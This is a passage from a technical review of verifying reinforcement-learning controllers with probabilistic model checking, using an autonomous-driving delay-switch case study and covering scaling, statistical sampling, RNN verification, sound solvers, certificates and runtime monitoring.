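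The stricter limits restrict the share of drives that use fallback 2, in either C2 or C4. The most favourable mixture for time to collision combines C3 with C4. If *s* is the share of C4, the car has a low time to collision in 6.63% − 3.55% × *s* of steps, so meeting the 3.5% limit requires *s* to be at least 0.88. With the same mixture, the car is off the lane in 16.39% + 1.11% × *s* of steps, so meeting the 16.9% limit requires *s* to be at most 0.46. The next table gives the corresponding bound for each limit, computed for the mixture most favourable to that limit.

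| Measure | Looser limit | Share of fallback 2 | Stricter limit | Share of fallback 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller cost | 2.0 | any | 1.9 | at most 61% |
| Low time to collision | 4.0% | at least 74% | 3.5% | at least 88% |
| Short headway | 23% | at least 65% | 22% | at least 73% |
| Off the lane | 17.4% | at most 91% | 16.9% | at most 46% |

The stricter limits are far from achievable because each of the two following-distance limits conflicts with both the cost limit and the lane limit. Changing the configuration during a drive would not help, because the driving measures in the published model depend only on the share of steps spent in each configuration. The bounds of 88% and 46% therefore apply to shares of steps as well as shares of drives.

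### The result of the convex query

The convex query treats the four stricter limits as soft thresholds and searches for the achievable point with the smallest mean squared distance from them. Su and colleagues describe the result as a weighted combination of C1 to C4, with a cost of 1.9.

The driving measures in the table fit this description. A mixture of 25% C1 and 75% C2 has a low time to collision in 4.02% of steps, short headway in 21.8% and lane departure in 17.23%, all within about 0.1 percentage points of the reported values. The cost does not fit, because this mixture has a cost of 1.912. A mixture with a cost of only 1.9 can use fallback 2 in at most 61% of drives, and then headway is short in at least 23.6% of steps. Therefore, no mixture drawn once per drive can produce the reported point.

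The best such mixture uses C1 in 29% of drives and C2 in 71%. Its cost is 1.908. Time to collision is low in 4.2% of steps, headway is short in 22.4%, and the car departs from its lane in 17.2%. The mixture's mean squared error is 3.6 times that of the reported point.

There are at least three possible explanations:

- **The scheduler had more freedom than the choice among C1 to C4.** The full listing lets the scheduler keep a fallback in control after it could have handed back. Each configuration then has a range of possible costs, and the table may show a value above the lowest. This would explain why the cost lands exactly on its soft threshold of 1.9. If the cost is left out of the loss, the mixture closest to the other three thresholds gives 3.91%, 21.91% and 17.24%, again within 0.1 percentage points of the reported values.
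- **The costs of the two mixed designs were swapped.** The plain average cost of C1 to C4 is 1.901, and the 25/75 mixture costs 1.912. The table has these the other way round, with 1.9116 for the equal mix and 1.9000 for the convex query. However, the text also gives 1.9 for the convex query.
- **The reported point is not achievable.** The algorithm also computes an outer point, which has a lower loss than any achievable point until the search ends. An early stop or an output error could have put this point in the table.

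The extra freedom seems the most likely explanation because it accounts for all four numbers without assuming an error in the table. It would also mean that C1 to C4 are not the only corners of the achievable set, as the paper states.

The tool's documentation, *MOPMC*, defines the mean-squared-error query as minimising the squares of the totals themselves, with the thresholds as hard bounds. That query would be infeasible with the stricter limits and would return C1 without any bounds, so the published result must come from a different set-up. The tool can export the scheduler it finds, and computing that scheduler's four totals directly would settle the question.

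The loss also gives the measures very unequal influence. Moving from C1 to C2 changes headway by 13 percentage points but lane departure by only 1.1. After squaring, headway accounts for about 66% of the distance between the two configurations, cost for 28%, time to collision for 5% and lane departure for 0.4%. Lane departure therefore has almost no effect on the query's result, although Su and colleagues list it among the hard objectives that a real design must guarantee.

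### Simulated drives with the switch

Su and colleagues then put the design from the convex query back into the simulator and ran it at five average delays. Each cell shows the value without the switch, then the value with it.

| Average delay | 10th percentile of time to collision | Median headway | Steps off the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s | 17.6 → 17.3 s | 3.83 → 4.25 s | 0.63% → 4.11% |
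| 0.15 s | 15.4 → 19.4 s | 3.75 → 4.95 s | 3.54% → 9.96% |
| 0.20 s | 14.5 → 23.7 s | 3.97 → 5.86 s | 11.52% → 17.22% |
| 0.25 s | 13.4 → 29.4 s | 4.15 → 6.78 s | 19.23% → 26.80% |
| 0.30 s | 12.7 → 37.7 s | 4.29 → 7.79 s | 28.49% → 35.67% |

The switch increases the distance to other cars at every delay above 0.1 seconds, and the gain grows with the delay. It also makes the car leave its lane more often at every delay. At 0.1 seconds, the switch is hard to justify, because time to collision gets slightly worse and lane departures rise more than sixfold.

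This happens because the fallbacks' rules use only headway and time to collision. Su and colleagues acknowledge that this design improves safety along the road but reduces lateral stability. No choice of threshold can avoid this trade-off, but a fallback that also steered back to the centre of the lane might.

At a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car with the switch keeps a median headway of 7.79 seconds, compared with 4.84 seconds for the learned controller without delay. The car may simply be driving slowly. The study does not report speed or travel time, although speed is the agent's main goal in the standard task. The only penalty for cautious driving is the controller cost, and its values of 1 and 2 are assumptions. The results therefore do not show how much performance the switch gives up.

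The comparison with the equal mix of C1 to C4 shows the same pattern. The design from the convex query keeps longer distances than the mix but leaves the lane more often at all five delays. Su and colleagues conclude that the convex query gives the better trade-off at every delay except 0.1 seconds. That conclusion holds if distance matters more than lane keeping. Four of the five measures in their comparison concern distance, because they count both a percentile and a percentile rank for time to collision and for headway.

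### How well the model predicted the simulation

At an average delay of 0.2 seconds, the results of model checking and simulation can be compared directly.

| Design | Measure | Model | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex query | low time to collision | 4.00% | 4.02% |
| Convex query | short headway | 21.89% | 21.96% |
| Convex query | off the lane | 17.23% | 17.22% |
| Equal mix | low time to collision | 4.81% | 4.89% |
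| Equal mix | short headway | 24.76% | 25.04% |
| Equal mix | off the lane | 16.98% | 16.95% |

For the convex query, the model and the simulation agree to within 0.1 percentage points. This shows that the estimates are repeatable and the averaging is correct, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the model only averages driving probabilities from the same simulator.

For the equal mix, the plain averages of C1 to C4 (4.90%, 25.14% and 16.96%) are closer to the simulation results than the model's results are. The simulation may have picked one configuration per drive, whereas the model drew a new one at every configuration choice, in which case the two columns describe different designs.

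The comparison leaves out controller cost, the only total that depends on how the switch works, including its takeover probabilities and minimum stay. Counting the fallback's steps in the simulator would test how the model represents the switch and might also explain the odd costs of C1 and C3. A design that changes configuration during a drive would be a harder test, because the model assumes that the driving measures adjust immediately.

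### Leaving the switch off

Every scheduler in the model must use one of the four configurations, and even under the best scheduler, the car is off its lane in 16.39% of steps. In simulation without a switch, the figure is 11.52%. Model checking could not find this lower value because the model did not include the option of never switching.

Adding the option of driving without the switch as a fifth choice changes the result. A drive without the switch has a cost of 1, with a low time to collision in 10% of steps, short headway in 50% and lane departure in 11.52%. For example, the designer could leave the switch off in 6% of drives and use C2 in the rest.

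| Measure | Convex query | 6% no switch, 94% C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Controller cost | 1.900 | 1.877 |
| Low time to collision | 4.00% | 3.51% |
| Short headway | 21.89% | 20.5% |
| Off the lane | 17.23% | 17.14% |

This mixture is better than the reported optimum on all four measures, which shows that the optimum from the convex query is optimal only among the options in the model. The mixture would be a strange design for a real car, since one drive in 17 would have no protection against delays. Thresholds of 0.3 or 0.5 seconds would be more sensible additions, because they keep protection against long delays and let the learned controller handle short ones. Each would need new simulations to estimate its driving probabilities.

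Even with the fifth option, the designer could not meet the stricter limits. Keeping steps with a low time to collision to at most 3.5% would mean leaving the switch off in at most about 6% of drives, and lane departure would still be above 17%.

### Sensitivity to the estimated probabilities

To check how much errors in the probabilities matter, Su and colleagues changed the probabilities by 1.5% to 15% and repeated the convex query. Each box plot contains 40 values, from raising or lowering each of the 20 probabilities, so the test appears to change one probability at a time. The results spread out as the changes grew, but the median stayed close to the original value, and Su and colleagues conclude that the query is stable.

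The median is a poor measure of stability in this test. Only four of the 20 probabilities concern headway, so at most eight of the 40 values include a direct change to it. In the rest, headway can change only if the query selects a different scheduler. The median would stay near the original value even if the results with direct changes were far from it, so the extreme values are more informative.

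Lane departure is especially sensitive because the model stores the probability of being on the lane, which is 82.5% for C2. Lowering that probability by 15% gives 70.1%, which raises lane departure from 17.5% to 29.9%. Raising it by 15% reduces lane departure to 5.1%. The same relative changes to C2's headway probability of 18.6% move it only to 15.8% and 21.4%.

Errors in several probabilities can also add up. If all four headway probabilities were 15% too low, the headway figure for any fixed mixture would be too. For the design from the convex query, the true value would be about 26% instead of 22%.

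A wrong delay distribution would cause a larger error of this kind. Changing the takeover probability of 0.61 by 15% corresponds to an average delay between 0.15 and 0.28 seconds. The driving probabilities in the model stay the same across this range, but in the simulator, the same design is off the lane for 10.0% of steps at an average delay of 0.15 seconds and 26.8% at 0.25 seconds. A better sensitivity test would vary the average delay and re-estimate all the driving probabilities for each value.

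### Limits on applying the results elsewhere

Su and colleagues say their findings on delay apply to other systems only under several conditions. The delay must be a noticeable fraction of the time between decisions, since the harm in their tests became obvious at about 10%. The surroundings must change quickly, as they do in traffic. The controller must drive well without delays, or there is little performance to lose. They add that other measures or cut-offs could give different results, and that good fallbacks may be hard to design for some tasks.

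They also point out that a controller able to adapt to elapsed time would reduce the effect of delays by itself. They compare the switch only with a network trained without delays, which is probably the easiest baseline to beat. Earlier researchers have developed learning algorithms for random delays, and a network trained that way might keep its lane at 0.2 seconds without any fallback. Testing one in the same simulator would show how much the switch still helps.

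## How far the methods scale and what they leave unchecked

The 40-step switch model has about 77,000 states, and Storm, PRISM and MOPMC can each check an achievability query on it in under two seconds. A model that included the surrounding traffic would have many more states, and driving a real car involves more than four objectives. Su and colleagues cite a review that found up to 95 evaluation measures in research on one driving simulator.

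### Run times by states and by objectives

Su and colleagues timed the three tools on a computer with a graphics processor (GPU), which can update many states at once, and stopped any query that reached 1,000 seconds. They varied the number of states by raising the switch model's step cap. The table gives times in seconds for achievability queries.

| Step cap | States | Storm | PRISM | MOPMC, GPU | MOPMC, no GPU |
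|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19,317 | 0.23 | 1.32 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 480,197 | 3.91 | 13.20 | 2.73 | 5.08 |
| 200 | 1,920,297 | 20.93 | 95.87 | 16.17 | 40.37 |

Raising the cap tenfold gives about a hundred times as many states, and Storm's run time grows by a similar factor. At the largest size, MOPMC with the GPU takes about a quarter less time than Storm, but without the GPU it takes almost twice as long. Forejt and colleagues made a larger difference in 2012 by replacing linear programming with value iteration, which extended multi-objective checking to models more than ten times larger.

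To vary the number of objectives, Su and colleagues used a second model that allows up to 100.

| Objectives | Storm | PRISM | MOPMC, GPU | MOPMC, no GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.81 | 1.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 24.63 | 2.31 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 150.78 | 2.74 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| 10 | over 1,000 | 3.02 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| 100 | over 1,000 | 49.72 | 2.21 | 7.82 |

Each objective after the seventh multiplies Storm's running time by about six. MOPMC is fast here even without the GPU, so the difference comes mainly from the algorithm. A likely reason is the computation needed to describe the achievable set explicitly, since shapes can have far more corners in higher dimensions. A cube has 8 corners in three dimensions and 1,024 in ten. Storm's running time also depends on the model. On a standard benchmark about forming teams, Storm solved a ten-objective query in 0.20 seconds on a model with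 12,475 states but timed out on one with 96,665.

Convex queries take longer because the search must run many times. On the switch model with 1.92 million states, MOPMC needed 92 seconds with the GPU and 741 seconds without it.

### When a convex query reaches its limit

Seven of the 64 convex-query runs in the comparison reached MOPMC's limit of 200 rounds. The optimality theorem does not cover these runs, but it can still be possible to bound their error. The outer approximation contains the achievable set in every round, so the outer point's loss is never higher than the best achievable loss. If the inner point lies within the hard bounds and the solver's values are exact, the inner point's loss exceeds the best achievable loss by at most the difference between the inner and outer points' losses.

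For example, if the three-action query stopped after its second round, the engineer would know that the inner point's loss was at most 0.0097 above the minimum. If it stopped after the first round, the inner point would be unusable because it breaks the hard bound. The engineer could still search the mixtures found so far for one within the bounds, without further model checking. A tool that stops early should therefore report the gap in loss and whether the point satisfies the hard bounds.

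Whether a run reaches the limit is hard to predict. With a step cap of 60, MOPMC finished in 33 rounds on the GPU but reached the limit without the GPU. With a cap of 120, it reached the limit on the GPU but finished in 21 rounds without the GPU. Small numerical differences probably made the two versions' runs diverge from each other.

### Why models grow so fast

Each new variable multiplies the number of possible states by the number of values that variable can take, a problem known as state explosion. In COOL-MC's collision-avoidance example, an agent and two obstacles can each be in any of 100 cells, which gives 100³ (one million) states. A third obstacle would raise this to 100 million. A highway model that recorded the distance and relative speed of four nearby cars, with ten levels for each, would also have 100 million states. Storing a single number for each of those states would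 take 0.8 GB, not counting the transitions.

Modellers can avoid this growth by omitting details, as the switch model omits traffic history, or by merging states into regions, which loosens the bounds.

The size of the neural network matters mainly for methods that analyse its weights. Each unit of the form max(0, *x*) is either active or inactive, so a network with *n* units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. Bacci and Parker's controllers had 192 units and therefore up to 6 × 10⁵⁷ combinations. Verification tools can rule out many at once, but Marzari and colleagues note that the worst-case time of exact methods grows exponentially with network size. A tool that only queries the network, such as COOL-MC, evaluates it once per state, so a network with twice as many weights takes about twice as long to query.

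Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, reduce the number of queries. Their method starts with an MDP of the environment and works as follows:

1. Compute the highest and lowest probability of staying safe from each state, over all possible controllers.
2. Rank the states by how much the choice of action there can change the highest probability.
3. Query the network in the top-ranked states, and remove the actions that it does not choose there.
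4. Repeat until the two probabilities are close enough in every state.

Once the lowest probability from a state meets the safety requirement, the method has proved the network safe from that state, even if it never queried the network in most other states. This could save much of the time that Gross and Spieker spent on calls to the network. It does not help with state explosion, because the method still needs the whole MDP. A faster version groups similar states and tests only some from each group, but it can miss unsafe decisions.

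Nobody can yet say which closed-loop method scales best. In their July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for closed-loop verification, and their timing comparison covers only single decisions under sensor noise. The published run times of MOSAIC and COOL-MC do not show which scales better, because they come from different problems and the two tools give different kinds of guarantee.

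### Sampling schedulers instead of exploring states

Statistical model checking estimates a result from random simulated runs, so it does not have to store the whole model. For a trained network, this is ordinary testing with a confidence interval. Finding a good scheduler is harder because a simulator needs a rule for making choices before it can run.

D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, pick whole schedulers at random, each represented by a 32-bit number. In every state, the simulator hashes this number together with the state and uses the result to select a choice. A scheduler therefore always makes the same choice in a given state without a stored table, so memory use does not grow with the number of states.

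The method simulates each sampled scheduler and computes a confidence interval for each objective. These intervals form a box around the scheduler's estimated point. Mixtures of the worst corners of all the boxes give an inner approximation of the achievable set, which is correct with the chosen confidence, 90% in the experiments. The method cannot give an outer approximation in finite time, because an unsampled scheduler might be better. It can therefore show that a set of thresholds is achievable, but not that it is unachievable.

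The table compares the method with exhaustive model checking on Pareto queries. The last column gives the factor by which the points found must improve to cover the true Pareto curve, so 1 is perfect. The ranges span different settings of the method.

| Benchmark | Objectives | States | Exhaustive checking | Sampling | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-sea treasure, small | 2 | 2,400 | 0.4 s | 1.7–3.5 s | 1.02–1.34 |
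| Deep-sea treasure, large | 2 | 26.1 million | over 1 hour | 2.5–28 s | 1.71–3.08 |
| Breakable bottles, large | 3 | 40.6 million | over 1 hour | 9.8–28 s | 43.5–117 |
| Fruit tree, small | 6 | 317 | over 1 hour | 10 s–8.4 min | 1.00–1.42 |
| Fruit tree, large | 2 | 2.7 billion | over 1 hour | 2.7–11 s | unknown |

The fourth row shows again that the number of objectives can be a problem even when the model is tiny. The third row shows how poor the sampled schedulers can be. If a good result requires the right decision in 30 states with two choices each, only about one random scheduler in a billion gets them all right, and each experiment sampled fewer than 10,000. Sampling can also be slower than exhaustive checking. On a resource-gathering model with about 3,500 states, exhaustive checking took 0.1 seconds, while sampling did not finish within ten minutes.

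### Controllers with memory

Engineers often use a recurrent network when a single observation leaves out something important, such as a car hidden behind a truck. The network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step to summarise what it has observed. It can therefore act differently in two identical traffic situations, so a model whose states record only the traffic has no single correct probability for what happens next.

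Adding the hidden state to the model's state solves this in principle, but the hidden state can differ after every history. With two possible observations per step, there are about a trillion histories of 40 steps. A scheduler for an MDP also sees the full state, so when the real controller sees only part of it, the minimum risk found by searching for a best scheduler may depend on information the controller does not have.

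Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ask what share of the hidden states that can occur in a given situation would lead to an unwanted action. They prove that computing this share exactly is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of any problem in NP. Their method, RNN-ProVe, estimates it:

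1. During training, record which hidden states occur in which situations.
2. Train a classifier on these records to recognise whether a hidden state could occur in a given situation.
3. Draw hidden states at random and discard those that the classifier rejects.
4. Run the network on the rest and count how often it chooses the unwanted action.

The experiments tested the method on robots that navigate a grid, where the unwanted action leads to a collision. The comparison method analyses whole ranges of hidden states. The margins have a stated confidence of 99%.

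| Grid | Range analysis | RNN-ProVe | Random hidden states, no classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1.44%, in 223 s | 1.42% ± 1.0 points | 23.9% |
| 8 × 8 | 13.0%, in 1,051 s | 13.4% ± 1.1 points | 21.2% |
| 16 × 16 | no result in 45 minutes | 0.8% ± 2.6 points | 4.9% |

After training, each RNN-ProVe estimate took less than 0.03 seconds. Without the classifier, its estimates are much too high because most random hidden states can never occur. Marzari and Marchesini applied RNN-ProVe to pairs of robots that push a box together and found unwanted actions in 1% to 2% of cases.

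The margin for the largest grid is three times the estimate and may still be too small. It includes the classifier's overall error rate of 1.6%, but only 13% of the samples pass the classifier. If the same error rate applies to the random samples and most errors are wrong acceptances, up to about 13% of the samples that pass could be hidden states that never occur.

The result also differs from a collision probability because it gives every possible hidden state the same weight, however often it occurs, and covers only one decision at a time. An engineer therefore cannot use it directly as a transition probability in an MDP. The method currently handles only discrete states and actions, and it relies on the training histories covering those that occur in use.

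### When value iteration stops too early

Even with a correct model, the solver can return a wrong number. Suppose that at each step a system fails with probability 10⁻⁷, finishes safely with probability 10⁻⁷ and otherwise continues. Failure and success are equally likely, so the true failure probability is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0 and reaches 10⁻⁷ after one round. If the program stops when values change by less than 10⁻⁶, it reports that first result. If it stops when the relative change is below 10⁻⁶, it reports about 0.083, after some 900,000 rounds. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, note that with either rule the error can be arbitrarily large, whatever the threshold.

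Interval iteration avoids this by running a second calculation that starts with 1 for every state from which the target might be reachable and approaches the answer from above. The program stops when the lower and upper values are close. The bounds below are for the maximum collision probability in the delay example, starting from normal.

| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
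| 10 | 0.0406 | 0.1621 |
| 20 | 0.0468 | 0.0617 |
| 40 | 0.0476 | 0.0478 |

In the slow example, the bounds would need about 69 million rounds to come within 10⁻⁶ of each other. That is a lot of computation, but the program would not stop early with a wrong answer.

If a scheduler can move between two states forever, the states form an end component, and each can keep an upper value of 1 because the other has it. The upper bound then never falls, so the program merges such states before it starts. D'Argenio and colleagues report that current multi-objective tools give inconsistent results on some models with these loops, and exclude such models from their own method.

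### Verified solvers and certificates

A sound algorithm can still be written down or implemented incorrectly. Kohlen and colleagues found that the published pseudocode of one improved form of value iteration has an omission that affects only one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark set. They also found that an implementation of interval iteration for expected rewards in mcsta, another model checker, never finishes on some inputs. Ordinary computer arithmetic also introduces rounding errors.

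One version of interval iteration for reachability probabilities has a machine-checked proof that runs from the mathematics of MDPs down to the low-level code. The algorithm rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so rounding cannot make a bound wrong. The verified code is part of the model checker mcsta and is competitive in speed with unverified tools. The proof does not cover the rest of mcsta, such as the code that builds the MDP from its description.

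A certificate lets users check a result without trusting the solver. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) extended Storm to return certificates containing a claimed bound for every state. A small program checks upper bounds on a probability by substituting them into the Bellman equation once. If no value increases, all the bounds are correct.

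Suppose a solver claims that the collision probability in the delay example is at most 0.05 from normal and 0.15 from delayed, under any scheduler. The check takes two lines:

normal: 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.05

delayed: max(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05, 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.145

Neither result is above the claimed value, so the bounds hold.

Lower bounds need more evidence because, for a state that only loops back to itself, any probability of reaching the target satisfies the equation. The certificate therefore also includes an upper bound on each state's distance from the target, which shows that the target is reachable.

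Chatterjee and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof that the method is correct and generated a verified checker that uses exact fractions. Ordinary rounding often made the solver's values fail the check, but rounding in the safe direction produced many more valid certificates. The checks also exposed bugs in the code the team had added to Storm.

These certificates cover one probability or expected reward at a time. *Fixed Point Certificates* notes that other certificates, based on linear programming, cover several objectives. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes these Farkas certificates and points out that, for a single probability, they cover only the initial state and one fixed bound.

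An engineer can also reduce an achievability query to simpler checks. They can confirm a positive answer by verifying the totals of the schedulers in the mixture, and a negative answer by verifying a bound on one weighted sum, such as the one from the last round of the three-action example.

In most driving models, numerical error is probably much smaller than the error in the estimated probabilities. Numerical error matters most when failures are very rare and runs are very long, which is common in reliability analysis.

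### After retraining or a change in the environment

A retrained network may choose different actions, and a new road or sensor can change the transition probabilities. Some results still hold after such changes, depending on their assumptions.

| Result | After retraining | After a change in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Risk computed from the network's Markov chain | no longer valid | no longer valid |
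| Best or worst value over all controllers | still valid | no longer valid |
| Pranger and colleagues' bounds, based on some of the network's decisions | valid if the new network makes the same decisions in those states | no longer valid |
| Worst case of an interval MDP | valid if the true probabilities are still within the ranges | valid if the true probabilities are still within the ranges |
| Safety proof of a Simplex system | still valid | valid if the model of the system's motion still holds |

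On the frozen lake, for example, retraining the network would mean recomputing its 0.18 risk of falling in, but not the limit of 0.822 on any controller's success. The third row suggests that engineers can check a retrained network with little computation by querying it in the same states as before, then repeat the analysis only if a decision has changed.

Changes in the environment are harder to notice because they may happen unannounced. Marzari and colleagues list as an open question whether a guarantee should apply to the policy, the policy together with one environment, or a set of possible environments. An interval MDP describes such a set, but someone still has to check that the real environment belongs to it.

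A runtime monitor can do part of this by comparing the system's behaviour with the model's assumptions. A single transition to which the model assigns zero probability proves the model wrong. Changes in frequency take longer to detect. If the probability of a delay rises from 0.10 to 0.15 per step, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has an 80% chance of detecting the change after about 250 steps. If the fallback's collision probability rises from 0.01 to 0.015, the same test needs about 2,800 uses of the fallback, during which about 42 collisions would occur. Engineers should therefore monitor frequent events that come before collisions, such as delays and short headways. If the monitor repeats its test as data arrive, it needs a confidence sequence to keep the overall false-alarm rate from rising.

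A monitor can also test a model's structure. In the switch model with a fixed configuration, a short headway is equally likely after a short headway and after a long one. A log of real drives would soon show whether this is true. But a monitor can only check what it records. A wet road lengthens braking distances without delaying observations, so a monitor that tracks only delays would not detect the longer braking distances.
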